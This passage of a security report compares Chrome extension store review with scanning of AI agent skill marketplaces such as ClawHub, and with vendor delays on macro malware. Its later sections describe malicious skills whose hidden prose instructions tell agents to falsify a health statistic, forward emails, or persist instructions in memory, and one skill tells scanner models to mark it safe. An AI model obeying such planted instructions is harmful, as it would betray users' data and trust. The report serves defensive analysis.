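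Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, also found that removal usually took months. They downloaded extensions from the store every day for four years and recorded the reasons Google gave for removing them. Only 13% of the extensions that Google removed for breaking its rules were gone within a month.

| Source | Which malicious extensions | What the researchers timed | Result |
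|---|---|---|---|
| Jagpal and colleagues | Those Google found among all submissions over three years | Creation to detection | Half within 25 minutes, 90% within three months |
| Hsu and colleagues | Those Google removed from the store, 2020–2023 | Last update to removal | 380 days on average |
| Moreno and colleagues | Those Google labelled as malware, 2020–2024 | Release of the offending version to removal | Median of 282 days |

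The studies counted different extensions, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other. Google could see every extension developers submitted, while outside researchers could see only what appeared in the store, through programs that checked it once a day. The researchers would usually have missed an extension that Google blocked before publication or removed within an hour.

Suppose attackers submit 1,000 malicious extensions. Google blocks 960 immediately, and the other 40 stay in the store for 380 days each. Google could report that it stopped most of them immediately, and the average stay for all 1,000 would be about 15 days. Outside researchers would see only the 40 and report an average of 380 days. Both reports would be correct, because Google's measures how well the store filters submissions and the researchers' measures how long malicious extensions stay in the store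 after getting through. Detection may also have become slower between the studies, but the figures can't show this.

### Less than 1% of installations

Hsu and colleagues also counted 280 million installations of the malicious extensions by adding up each extension's users, so someone with three of them counts three times. In June 2024, Google announced that less than 1% of all installations from its store that year had been "found to include malware".

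Both figures can be true. They cover different years, and Google may have improved in the meantime. They also measure different things. For example, an extension might gain a million users by 2022, turn malicious through an update in 2023, and gain another 5,000 users in 2024 before Google removes it. Hsu and colleagues' method would count 1,005,000 users, assuming that nobody had uninstalled it. Google's figure for 2024 would include only the 5,000 installations from that year.

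Google's figure also covers only malware that had been found. Google published it less than six months into 2024, but malware that got into the store typically stayed there for much longer than that. Many of the malicious extensions that people installed early in the year had probably not yet been found. The share could only rise as Google found them, so the figure is better understood as a minimum.

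Even a small percentage can affect many people. Google did not give the number of installations, but if there had been 500 million, 0.5% would be 2.5 million installations of malware.

### Copies of extensions that Google had already removed

Some of the malware that stayed in the store should have been easy to find, because Google had already removed extensions much like it. Moreno and colleagues built SimExt to look for similar extensions. It examines each extension's manifest and code, runs the code in a simulated environment, and converts the results into a list of numbers. It then groups extensions with similar lists. In a test on 220 pairs of extensions, it correctly judged whether the two were similar 83% of the time.

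The study then looked at the 100,957 extensions in groups where Google had removed at least one extension for breaking its rules. Google had taken down 72% of them, and developers had withdrawn another 11%. The other 17%, or 17,021, were still in the store. The study also reports that 86% of the extensions were republished versions of extensions Google had removed, and concludes that Google did not learn from its past decisions.

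Most of these extensions were not malware, though the finding is still a serious criticism of the review process. In the largest groups, 83% of the extensions displayed wallpaper in new tabs, often hundreds of near-identical ones with pictures of different celebrities or cars. Google restricted these in 2021 mainly because they were repetitive. Similarity also doesn't prove a violation, because criminals sometimes copy code from honest extensions. The 17,021 are better seen as a list for reviewers to check than as a count of harmful extensions.

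Google searches for copies of malicious extensions, but apparently not consistently. In 2020, after outside researchers reported a group of malicious extensions with 1.7 million installations, Google looked for similar ones and removed more than 500. Sophos' *Google pulls 500 malicious Chrome extensions after researcher tip off* quotes Google as saying it does "regular sweeps" for similar code and behaviour. Hsu and colleagues found evidence of one such sweep in October 2020, when Google removed almost all of a group of 863 similar extensions within five days. But they also found nine screenshot tools that shared a script. Google removed three of them for policy violations in January, February and March 2023, although their code was identical and had not changed.

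Google was also lenient with developers who repeatedly broke the rules, even though its policy is to suspend them. One developer had had 1,041 extensions removed for malware by May 2023 and still had 434 in the store. Moreno and colleagues identified 6,156 publishers with more than one removed extension, and 663 of them still had suspect extensions available.

### When the label is wrong

Google labels many of the extensions it removes with a reason, and since version 117 Chrome has used these labels to decide how to handle installed copies. According to Moreno and colleagues, Chrome disables extensions labelled as malware but only shows a warning about those that broke other rules. A wrong label can therefore leave a harmful extension running.

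Google's labels were inconsistent. In one group of about 2,500 almost identical wallpaper extensions, it labelled 822 as malware, 829 as policy violations and 899 as minor policy violations. Moreno and colleagues examined a sample from groups like this one and found no meaningful difference in behaviour. Chrome therefore either disabled hundreds of extensions that deserved only a warning or left more than 1,700 harmful ones running.

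Google also changed some of its decisions later. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, February 2026) reported 104 extensions that had returned to Chrome's store and had at some point carried the malware label. A return can be legitimate, for example when a developer recovers a hijacked account. But Google removed and reinstated one extension several times without any change to its version. It removed the extension again in July 2024 without publishing a reason, and did not label it as malware until March 2025.

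### Why trained classifiers got worse

Classifiers like the one in WebEval learn from malware that people have already identified, so they may miss new kinds. In *It's not Easy*, Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters, using 7,140 extensions that Google had removed as malicious and 63,598 that were probably harmless. They trained one classifier on the extensions' code, one on other information such as permissions, file sizes and user reviews, and one on both.

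The researchers first trained the three classifiers on a random 80% of the extensions and tested them on the rest. All three were about 98% accurate. A program that called every extension harmless would have been right about 90% of the time, but the classifiers missed only about 5–6% of the malicious extensions.

A random split makes the task unrealistically easy, because the classifier can learn from extensions that are newer than those in the test. A store has to judge new extensions using only old examples. When the researchers removed all malicious extensions from 2023 from the training data, the classifiers did much worse on that year's malware:

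| Classifier | Missed, malware from before 2023 | Missed, malware from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 6% | 79% |
| Other information | 4% | 54% |
| Both | 4% | 66% |

The researchers attribute this to "concept drift", a gradual change in what both malicious and harmless extensions look like. For example, the word "wallpaper" in an extension's summary was among the most useful signs of malware in some years but not in others. Manifest V3 made the problem worse. In 2021, the combined classifier had not been trained on any malicious V3 extensions, and it detected only 16% of them. After training on that year's examples, it detected 45% in 2022.

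These were not Google's classifiers, and Google has a steady supply of new verdicts from its own reviewers. Each month, the researchers retrained the classifier with the correct answers for the 15 extensions it was least certain about. It made noticeably fewer mistakes over the year, while retraining on 15 extensions chosen at random did not help. Human reviewers are therefore most useful where the classifier is unsure, and a store still needs them once its classifier works well.

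The classifiers also found malware that Google had missed. All three flagged 1,131 of 35,462 newer extensions. Google removed 28 of these for malware before the researchers began checking by hand. They examined 200 others and confirmed that 40 were malicious, with 11 million users between them. The researchers reported the 40 to Google in May 2024. By September 2025, Google had taken down 17, the developers had updated another 17, and six were still available unchanged.

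If a store misses a malicious extension, antivirus software and user ratings are unlikely to warn users about it. Rosenzweig and colleagues submitted the 7,140 known malicious extensions to VirusTotal, which checks files with more than 70 security products. Only 293 triggered a warning from any of them. Hsu and colleagues found that, among extensions with ratings, malicious and harmless ones both had a median score of about five stars out of five.

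### Removed from Chrome, still available for Edge

Microsoft's Edge browser can run most Chrome extensions, and developers often publish the same extension in both the Chrome and Edge stores. When Google removes an extension for malware, Microsoft has a good reason to check the copy in its own store.

Chaudhry and colleagues started with 6,000 pairs of extensions that appeared to be the same product in the Chrome and Edge stores, and selected the pairs whose Chrome version Google had removed for malware. They compared the code of the two versions, then examined the closest matches by hand. Eleven malicious extensions, with almost 134,000 users, were still in the Edge store when the study period ended in March 2025, an average of 551 days after Google removed the Chrome versions.

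One extension was a screen recorder that its developer advertised to "privacy-conscious users". Every two days it collected the user's Facebook cookies and sent them to an outside server. Google removed it in August 2024, but it stayed in the Edge store for more than a year and received two updates there.

In December 2025 the researchers reported seven extensions that were still malicious and available. Microsoft confirmed and removed five of them within a day. It could evidently recognise the malware quickly once told about it, so the long delay arose mainly because it had not used information that Google had already made public. The true number of such extensions is probably higher, because the study could match only extensions with similar names, developers and descriptions, and developers of malicious extensions were more likely than others to use different names in the two stores.

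Neither Microsoft nor Mozilla publishes its reasons for removing extensions, so Google can't learn from their decisions in the same way. Google itself gave no reason for 72% of the removals in the study's data, although developers may have withdrawn some of those extensions themselves.

### Counting victims

Google's review succeeded in stopping many malicious extensions. Google (2019) reported that it was blocking about 1,800 malicious uploads a month, that it had increased its number of reviewers by more than 400% in a year, and that the rate of malicious installations had fallen by 89% since early 2018. Without this work, anyone could easily have filled the store with malware. But Google did not give the original rate, so we cannot tell how many people still installed malware after the fall.

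The number of victims is less encouraging. The 280 million installations that Hsu and colleagues counted were of extensions that Google removed after these improvements, although some users may have installed them earlier. The malware that got through was often unusually popular. Malicious extensions averaged 27,000 users each, compared with 11,000 for harmless ones. A quarter of the malicious extensions had more than 5,000 users, whereas three-quarters of the harmless ones had 220 or fewer.

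A better measure of harm would multiply the number of users by the time they were exposed. A malicious extension with 1,000 users that stays up for ten days produces 10,000 user-days of exposure, while one with a million users that stays up for 380 days produces 380 million. To reduce exposure, a store should check popular extensions more often and more thoroughly. Moreno and colleagues found little sign that Google did this. The extensions it had removed had about as many users (a median of 12) as the similar ones it had left in the store (a median of 17).

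More frequent checks would help most against extensions that spy on people for months. They would help less against an attacker who takes over a trusted extension and needs only a day or two, as in the attacks on Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet. Remote removal comes too late in such attacks unless someone notices the malware within hours, so the store's best chance to protect users is to review the update before releasing it. Google's review let the malicious update through in both cases.

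## Scanning and review of agent skills

A marketplace for agent skills has to review submissions much as a browser extension store does, but it also has to check prose. Marketplaces mostly rely on automated scanners for this review, and the scanners use some or all of the methods below.

| Method | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Malware signatures | Compares files with known malware | New malware and harmful instructions in prose |
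| Code analysis | Searches scripts for risky patterns without running them | Harmful instructions in prose and code that the skill downloads later |
| Language-model review | A model reads the instructions and scripts and judges what the skill would do | Text that misleads the model and anything outside the package |
| Test run | Runs the skill in an isolated environment and records what happens | Behaviour that does not occur during the test |

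A test run gives the most direct evidence, but it takes longer than reading files, and an agent may behave differently from one run to the next. Researchers have used test runs more than marketplaces have. According to a notice on ClawHub, the marketplace's own scanner, ClawScan, does not run the skills it checks.

### ClawHub's pipeline with VirusTotal

In February 2026, after the ClawHavoc campaign, ClawHub began to check every new skill with VirusTotal. OpenClaw described the process as follows:

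1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into a ZIP archive, along with the publisher's details and the version history.
2. It computes a hash of the archive.
3. It looks for the hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already analysed an identical package, ClawHub uses that result.
4. Otherwise, it uploads the package for a new scan.
5. Code Insight, a VirusTotal tool based on a language model, reads the package and summarises what the skill does.
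6. ClawHub approves the skill if the verdict is "benign", adds a warning if it is "suspicious", and blocks downloads if it is "malicious".
7. It scans all active skills again every day.

The hash lookup saves time but matches only exact copies. Because the archive includes the publisher's details, the same malicious skill uploaded from a new account has a different hash and needs a new analysis.

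Only the fifth step examines prose. Code Insight reads SKILL.md first, then the scripts and other files. According to VirusTotal (2026), Code Insight ignores what the skill is supposed to do and looks for risks such as downloading and running outside code, reading sensitive data, or giving the agent unsafe instructions.

OpenClaw warned that the scanning was "not a silver bullet" and that a skill with a clean result could still be dangerous. Unit 42 soon found five malicious skills that had got past it. Suspicious skills also stayed available with a warning, so users had to decide whether to install them, as Office users once had to decide whether to enable macros.

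The daily scans help when VirusTotal starts detecting malware that it missed the first time. They are less useful when a skill's files are harmless but its instructions send the agent to a dangerous website.

### Scanners that disagree

By March 2026, the marketplaces' scanners had marked 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory as suspicious. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) investigated whether so many skills could really be malicious. They collected 238,180 different skills from these marketplaces and GitHub, and compared the marketplaces' results with those of a free scanner from Cisco and their own analysis with the language model GPT-5.3.

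| Scanner | Flagged on ClawHub | Flagged on skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's scanner | 41.9% | Not used |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | Not used |
| Agent Trust Hub | Not used | 13.8% |
| Snyk | Not used | 7.7% |
| Socket | Not used | 3.8% |
| The researchers' GPT-5.3 analysis | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco | 16.7% | 14.0% |

Much of the gap between the two marketplaces comes from their choice of scanners. ClawHub's overall rate was twice that of skills.sh, but Cisco's scanner gave them similar rates. ClawHub's skills may also be somewhat riskier, or at least look riskier, because 44.1% of them contain scripts, compared with at most 16% on the other marketplaces.

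The scanners also flagged different skills. Five of them had checked the same 27,111 skills on skills.sh, and 8,402 of those skills had at least one flag. Of these, 6,032 had a flag from only one scanner, and 33 had flags from all five. A user's impression of a skill therefore depends heavily on which scanner the marketplace chose. The disagreement doesn't prove that most flags were wrong, since one scanner may look for skills that steal passwords and another for manipulative instructions.

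Scanners flagged 19% of all skills on skills.sh and 16% of those with more than 1,000 installations, so popularity made little difference. If the flags mostly indicated malware, about one in six popular skills would be malicious, which is hard to believe.

### Checking flags against the repository

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that scanners raised false alarms because they examined each skill in isolation. For example, a skill that asks for a server's password looks dangerous by itself, but the request makes sense if the skill belongs to a well-documented project for managing servers.

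To test this, the researchers started with 8,153 cases that both Cisco's scanner and their own analysis had flagged as serious. They randomly sampled 3,000 and were able to copy the surrounding GitHub repository for 2,887. They then used a language model to compare each skill with parts of the repository's documentation and code. The model assessed whether the skill and repository had the same purpose and whether anything else in the repository looked malicious. The researchers combined these assessments with a score for the repository's age, size, activity and popularity.

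Only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two researchers also tried to check 20 randomly chosen repositories by hand. Two of the repositories had disappeared, and both researchers judged the other 18 benign.

This is good evidence that many flags were false alarms, but 0.52% is not a reliable estimate of how many flagged skills were malicious. The manual check covered only 18 repositories, and even if 15% of the repositories had been malicious, a random sample of that size would have contained none of them about 5% of the time. The language model also received at most 100 lines from each of three code files, so it could have missed malware elsewhere.

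An attacker can also build a convincing repository. The attacker behind the fake Paperclip skills copied the real project's code, so this method might well have shown the skills as matching their repository.

The sample also left out ClawHub, because its skills do not come with a GitHub repository. The study therefore did not retest the skills behind the 46.8% figure. The true share of false alarms could be quite different on ClawHub, where researchers had found the largest campaign.

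The method cost about one cent per skill, or about $24 for the whole sample, which is cheap enough for wide use. A marketplace could use it to decide which flags human reviewers should check first, without automatically clearing every skill that has a plausible repository.

### A hypothetical base-rate example

Even an accurate scanner will produce mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Suppose that a marketplace has 98,380 skills and that 157 are malicious, the number that researchers confirmed in their study of that many skills. Suppose also that its scanner has a recall of 96.5%, as Google's WebEval did for extensions, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless skills. These would be the results:

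| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 152 | 5 | 157 |
| Harmless | 4,911 | 93,312 | 98,223 |
| Total | 5,063 | 93,317 | 98,380 |

The scanner finds almost all the malware, but only 152 of the 5,063 skills it flags are malicious, a precision of about 3%. If nearly 10% of the skills were malicious, as in the WebEval study, the same scanner's precision would be about 67%. Precision is much lower here only because there are many more harmless skills to flag by mistake for each malicious one.

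The true number of malicious skills may be higher than 157. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* reports that ESET found more than 3,000 malicious skills among roughly 900,000 in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the hypothetical scanner's precision would still be only about 6%.

A marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would remove thousands of harmless ones. If it only displayed warnings, users would soon notice that most flagged skills worked normally, and might start to ignore the warnings. It could also have people check every flag. Google's experts averaged 2.75 minutes per case, and at that speed the checks would take about 232 hours, but reviewers may need longer per skill to understand what it does.

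Reducing false alarms would help more than increasing recall. With perfect recall, the scanner would find only five more malicious skills, and its precision would still be about 3%. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag at most about 0.15% of harmless skills.

Real scanners can be much worse than this. *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) describes a small consultancy's test of SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA. SkillSpector approved the six skills that the consultancy had written itself, but flagged 39 of the 47 that came with its everyday tools. It advised against installing 15 skills, almost all of them official plugins. The test used SkillSpector in its simplest form, which checks for fixed patterns without a language model to judge the context.

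### What changes after a scan

A scan checks a package at one moment, but an agent may later run something different. The publisher can release a new version, as the attacker behind the fake Paperclip skills did. If the marketplace doesn't keep its own copy of a skill, a change of ownership on another website can also affect what users receive.

Holzbauer and colleagues found that skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, which at the time sent users to GitHub for the files, listed 121 skills whose links led to seven abandoned repositories. One of the skills had 2,032 downloads. Someone else could have taken over the repositories' old addresses and supplied different files. To prevent this, the researchers reserved the account names and advised the marketplaces to distribute the files themselves. ClawHub already did so, which made such takeovers less likely there.

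A marketplace that stores every file still doesn't control the websites that a skill tells the agent to consult. AIR Security demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill that offered to design web pages with Stitch, a Google tool. The content behind the skill's link changed after the skill had passed its checks. Hoppe later examined the experiment.

AIR got the skill into a marketplace repository with about 36,000 GitHub stars, so it appeared to be part of a popular project. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram and says that about 26,000 agents used it. All the scanners AIR tried had marked the skill as safe. According to The Hacker News (2026), the test only collected users' email addresses.

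AIR had a commercial interest too, because it was about to launch its own skills marketplace. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* separates AIR's unconfirmed claims from what others had shown, and Hoppe checked some of the evidence himself.

| Claim | Did anyone else verify it? |
|---|---|
| The skill's main file contained no malicious code | Yes. Hoppe read the file, which was still public in September |
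| The skill got into a popular marketplace repository | Yes. Hoppe found the submission and its review on GitHub |
| Scanners can miss attacks of this kind | Yes. The Next Web reports that others had demonstrated the weakness independently |
| The skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts | No |
| AIR could have taken full control of every agent | No |

Three weeks before AIR published its results, the security company Trail of Bits bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the scanners of the major registries. It concluded that a scanner checks a fixed package, while an attacker can keep changing the attack until it passes. This supports AIR's main point, even if the number of agents was much lower than 26,000.

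Rescanning the skill's files would not have helped, because they had not changed. The scanner would have needed to follow the link, and to follow it again after the page changed. A daily check could still miss a change that lasted only a few hours.

One alternative is to check files when the agent is about to use them. In June, VirusTotal (2026) described VT-sentinel, an add-on for OpenClaw that scans files as they appear in the folders the agent uses, and can block suspicious programs. This could catch malware that a skill downloads long after its review. But by default, VT-sentinel checks instruction files such as SKILL.md only by their hashes, to avoid uploading users' private prompts, so it would not recognise a malicious instruction file that VirusTotal had never seen.

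### MalSkillBench

A scanner's recall is hard to measure on a real marketplace because nobody knows how many malicious skills the marketplace contains. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides a test set of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from public registries and sharing sites, 27 came from existing test samples, and the other 3,214 were generated automatically.

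Their system generated these skills by adapting known attacks and inserting them into harmless skills. A real coding agent then used each skill in an isolated environment while the researchers' software recorded what happened. A skill entered the test set only if the harmful behaviour occurred, which it did for 94.5% of attacks through code but only 75.8% of attacks through written instructions. Written instructions are less reliable, probably because an agent does not always follow them.

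In a test of 12 detection tools, the strongest detector designed for skills found 98.4% of the attacks through code but did far worse on attacks through instructions. The best overall F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 88.6%.

Tools designed for other purposes did not work well on skills. Scanners for ordinary software packages check the code, and defences against prompt injection check the text, but an attack can depend on both. For example, a skill's instructions might have the agent prepare a file that looks harmless until a script in the skill uses it. Some of these tools also raised too many false alarms to be useful, with the worst raising 3,979 on the 4,000 harmless skills.

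VirusTotal's recall varied by 66 percentage points depending on which malicious skills were tested. It ranked near the bottom on the full test set but at the top on the skills from real marketplaces. Two accounts had published 81% of those marketplace skills, most of which used a fake prerequisite to get malware onto the computer. A tool that recognises one large campaign can do very well on such a sample, so a high score is weak evidence that it will detect the next campaign.

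The full test set has the opposite weakness because it covers many types of attack, some of which criminals may rarely use. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that a scanner misses most real malware. A marketplace needs to know how well a scanner detects both current campaigns and new methods.

The precision scores also need caution, because about half of the skills in the test set are malicious. A tool that caught 90% of the malware and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless skills would have a precision of about 90% on this test. In the hypothetical marketplace with 157 malicious skills, the same tool's precision would be just over 1%.

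### Malicious skills without malicious code

By October 2026, VirusTotal had analysed 35,878 skills submitted by people and services. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports that 6,637 were malicious and that 62% of these contained no malicious code; the harmful part was an instruction in ordinary language.

This is not an estimate of how common malicious skills are, because people may be more likely to submit skills that worry them. VirusTotal also used its own analysis to label skills as malicious, and some of those labels may be false alarms.

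The finding seems to conflict with *MalSkillBench*, which found almost no prompt injection among the real skills it collected. The difference may come partly from definitions. If a skill tells the agent to install a fake prerequisite, VirusTotal could count it as having no malicious code, because the malware is elsewhere. Guo and colleagues put such skills in a separate category for attacks that imitate a trusted program.

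Most of the malicious instructions were visible, although attackers had often made them look routine. VirusTotal found that 90 of the 6,637 skills (1.4%) contained instructions that the agent could read but that a person viewing the file in a browser or editor would probably not see. It describes this count as a lower bound.

One skill for looking up health statistics contained a hidden instruction to report a malaria figure as zero, whatever the real value. An email skill contained a hidden instruction to send copies of messages and a research file to an outside address. A user who checked only the visible text would have had no reason to suspect either.

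Attackers can also write instructions to the scanner. A language model that reviews skills therefore has to read an attacker's text without obeying it, just like the agents it is meant to protect. One skill included a message to automated reviewers claiming that it had passed an audit and telling them to mark it as safe. Code Insight flagged the skill despite the message.

Deleting a malicious skill may not undo its effects. Some skills included directions for agents to save instructions in their long-term memory or configuration files, where they could continue to influence the agent. VirusTotal recommends that agents ask for the user's explicit approval before a skill changes these files. It also advises reviewers to read the raw file and remove anything that hides text before scanning it. These two review steps are simple and would deal with most of the hiding methods VirusTotal found,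 but they would not help with visible instructions that merely sound reasonable.

### How ClawHub changed its reviews

ClawHub now relies mainly on its own system, ClawScan, to review skills. ClawScan's published code includes a setup that matches ClawHub's own, with two scanners and a language model as a judge. One version of OpenClaw's documentation describes VirusTotal's results as "malware telemetry", meaning supporting evidence. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* now lists the parts of an audit as ClawScan's risk analysis, SkillSpector, and A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent. It no longer lists VirusTotal.

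ClawScan checks whether a skill's name, description, requested access and contents fit together. A skill that publishes blog posts needs access to the user's blog, so ClawScan shouldn't treat that request as a sign of malware. Holzbauer and colleagues also put flags in context, but they used a repository, whereas ClawScan compares the parts of the package with each other.

An early example is Claw Secure Auditor, a skill that was supposed to check other skills. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) shows that the language model marked it as suspicious in March. The skill's documentation claimed to use VirusTotal and asked for an access key, but its code only searched files on the user's computer and excluded itself from the search. The model sensibly recommended asking the author for an explanation, since the mismatch could be deception or careless documentation.

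Such mismatches are common. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* describes a tool that compares skills' declared behaviour with their actual behaviour, and reports that the two differ in some way for most skills. A marketplace that blocked every mismatched skill would therefore lose most of its catalogue, but reviewers can use mismatches to decide where to look.

ClawHub also separates a skill's risk level from its audit status. The risk level describes how much harm the skill's access could do, while the status indicates how users should respond to the audit. A legitimate publishing tool might have a medium risk level and the status "Review", which means users should read the findings before installing it. ClawHub hides low-confidence findings, which should reduce the false alarms users see but could also hide an early sign of a real attack.

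ClawHub has become stricter about files that its scanners cannot read. Tencent's scanner, A.I.G, could not inspect compiled Python files, which contain code in a form meant for computers, so ClawHub rejects skills that include them until Tencent fixes the problem. This inconveniences some honest developers, but it prevents attackers from using such files to get code past A.I.G.

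## How long platform vendors took to act

On 6 September 1995, The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* reported that Microsoft expected to release a fix for the Concept macro virus that week. Microsoft did not block macros from the internet by default until July 2022, almost 27 years later. How long it took to act on macro malware depends on whether the first fix or the default block counts as the response.

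Four dates make it easier to compare vendors:

- **First known abuse** is when someone first publicly reported the attack. The abuse itself usually began earlier, so intervals measured from this date are minimums.
- **First optional defence** is when users, administrators or developers first had a protection that they could choose to use.
- **First effective default** is when the vendor first protected people who had changed no settings, without offering them an easy way to let the attack through.
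- **Enforcement for most users** is when that default reached most people who used the program.

A vendor's response time looks short if we stop counting at its first optional defence, even if hardly anyone used it. The response time also depends on when we start counting. Macro malware had a second wave in the 2010s, and if we count from 2014, Microsoft took about eight years to introduce its 2022 macro block.

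| Attack | First known abuse | First optional defence | First effective default | Enforcement for most users | From abuse to effective default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro viruses that copied themselves | By 6 September 1995 | September 1995 (expected) | 1999, in Word 2000 | Not known | About 4 years |
| Macro documents that asked readers to enable content | April 2014 (early large campaigns) | 22 March 2016 | 27 July 2022 | By 10 January 2023 for subscribers | 8 years 3 months |
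| Sideloaded Chrome extensions | May 2012 | 21 December 2012 (announced) | 27 May 2014, on Windows | 27 May 2014 on Windows, July 2015 on Macs (planned) | 2 years |
| Remotely hosted extension code | No firm date | January 2021 | January 2022, for new extensions only | July 2025 | Not known |
| Malicious skills on ClawHub | By 2 February 2026 | A sandbox, available by 2 February 2026 | None known, although scanning began in February 2026 | None known | Over 10 months so far |

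### Notes on the macro dates

Macros have two rows because Microsoft introduced an effective default twice. Word 2000 blocked unsigned macros from any source, but Microsoft's *Evaluate default security settings and privacy options for the 2007 Office system* (2009) confirms that this default lasted only until Office 2007. For about 15 years after that, Word's default was weaker than it had been in 1999. Ducklin writes that Microsoft took 20 years, or closer to 25, to block macros by default in files from the internet, which is correct for that block but does not account for the earlier one.

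The warning in Office 97 was not an effective default. *Microsoft Office 2000 Executable Content Security Risks and Countermeasures* (Christman, Kolencik and colleagues, 2002), a US National Security Agency report, points out that the warning included a box for turning off all future warnings. Administrators could not make users keep it on.

In the second wave of macro malware, Microsoft had a working block more than six years before making it the default, so the remaining delay was mainly about deciding whom to inconvenience.

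### Notes on the extension dates

In May 2012, Krebs on Security (2012) reported a Wikimedia Foundation warning that readers who saw advertisements on Wikipedia probably had a malicious browser extension. Krebs called this an apparent resurgence, so the problem began earlier.

The Chromium Blog published *No more silent extension installs* (2012) on 21 December. *Google Chrome 25 will disable silent extension installation* (The Next Web, 2012) explains that Chrome 25 would disable extensions that other programs had installed, but users could still enable them. In *Google blocks silent Chrome extension installation*, Santander Pelaez (2012) gave the Wikipedia advertisements as an example of what the change should stop. He also noted that Firefox had offered a similar control since version 8.

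Attackers got around Chrome's prompt, and in November 2013 Google announced that it would allow only extensions from its store. Kay gave January 2014 as the starting date for Windows. Google's *Hosting changes* later gave the end of February for the ordinary version of Chrome, and enforcement began on 27 May.

The rule also still allowed "inline installation", which since 2011 had let people install a store extension from the developer's own website. Leichtling was still recommending it to developers in May 2015. Twelve weeks later, Chromium Blog's *Protecting users from deceptive inline installation* (2015) announced that Google was disabling it for extensions linked to deceptive sites and advertisements, such as an advertisement that looked like a software update.

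### The end of Manifest V2

Google's ban on remotely hosted code came with Manifest V3, so it did not cover every extension until Chrome stopped running Manifest V2. Google announced V3 in October 2018, and the phase-out went as follows:

1. In January 2021, Chrome began to support V3, and developers could choose to use it.
2. In January 2022, the Chrome Web Store stopped accepting new public extensions written for V2. Existing ones continued to work.
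3. Google had planned to stop running V2 extensions in January 2023, but postponed this and later set a new schedule.
4. In June 2024, it began the phase-out in Chrome's preview versions, and in October it began to disable V2 extensions in the ordinary version.
5. By July 2025, it had disabled them for ordinary users, with no option to turn them back on.

Google applied the ban to new extensions in January 2022 but took another three and a half years to apply it to existing ones, almost seven years after announcing it. Measuring only to January 2022 understates the delay, because the ban did not yet affect extensions that people had already installed.

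### The 2022 macro rollback

Microsoft announced its macro block in February 2022 and planned to release it between April and June. Preview users began receiving it on 12 April. By June it had reached customers on the Current Channel, the update schedule that delivers new features soonest after the preview.

In early July, some customers noticed that Office had stopped blocking macros. On 6 July, Microsoft manager Angela Robertson told them that a rollback had started because of feedback, and apologised that it had begun before Microsoft announced it (The Hacker News, 2022). Microsoft notified administrators that Thursday and updated its public announcement on Friday to describe the rollback as temporary, according to HKCERT's *Microsoft says decision to unblock Office macros is temporary*.

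Microsoft did not publish the feedback, but customers' own complaints were mostly about legitimate files:

- Many organisations kept shared files on SharePoint, OneDrive or other cloud services and treated them as internal. Unless someone had marked those services as trusted, Office blocked the macros, as Ducklin explains.
- Some users could not find the "Unblock" box that was supposed to let them run a macro. Microsoft now warns that the box may not appear for files on a network share (a folder on a shared server). Even if it does appear, ticking it has no effect when Windows treats the share as part of the internet.
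- Some administrators thought it would be a burden for people to unblock several documents a day.
- One customer predicted that small and medium-sized businesses would "implode". TechRadar's *Microsoft has changed its mind about blocking Office macros by default* (2022) quotes the customer's complaint that Microsoft was designing for enterprises with large teams to manage its products.

On 20 July, Microsoft said it would resume the release. The block returned to the Current Channel on 27 July, three weeks after Robertson's comment. Endicott (2022) also reported the 27 July date at the time, in *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default*.

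The changes Microsoft described were to its instructions for users and administrators, which it had rewritten to explain, for example, what to do about files on SharePoint or a network share. This suggests that poor preparation caused much of the trouble, since organisations could already have marked their own servers as trusted. Better instructions would have helped less in a small business with nobody to follow them.

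The rollback probably did little harm in itself. It lasted three weeks, and administrators could keep the block on through the 2016 policy, as Ducklin (2022) advised in *That didn’t last! Microsoft turns off the Office security*. But people who relied on the default lost protection, and they were the people the block was supposed to help.

### Why vendors delayed

The rollback shows how many business files depended on macros. Microsoft had known about this problem since the 1990s. Its *Protecting Office Documents from Macro Viruses* warns that disabling the macros in a document built around them will effectively stop the document from working. When Microsoft redesigned Office's security for the 2007 version, one of its principles was to reduce threats "without limiting application functionality", according to its overview of the new system. This probably helps explain why Office 2007 made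 it easier to run unsigned macros.

Microsoft also had commercial reasons to leave macros available. Ducklin (2022), in *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default*, recalls that the security industry spent years asking for a way to install Office without VBA. He says Microsoft refused because customers and reviewers judge a program by what it does when first installed, and a version without macros would have looked worse than its competitors. Ducklin admits that he is simplifying, and he was part of the industry that made the request.

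When Microsoft blocked a useful macro, the customer complained to Microsoft, but when it let a malicious one run, the victim or the victim's bank usually paid for the damage. Microsoft also faced little early pressure. In September 1995, it said that fewer than 0.5% of the Word users who called for help were reporting problems with the Concept virus.

Google had more reason to act quickly on sideloaded extensions, because they were a leading cause of complaints from its Windows users. It introduced an effective default about two years after the Wikipedia warning. This fits the idea that vendors act faster when a problem affects them directly, but Google also had an easier task. Developers could move an extension to the store without affecting its users, while a company with thousands of old spreadsheets had no equally simple option.

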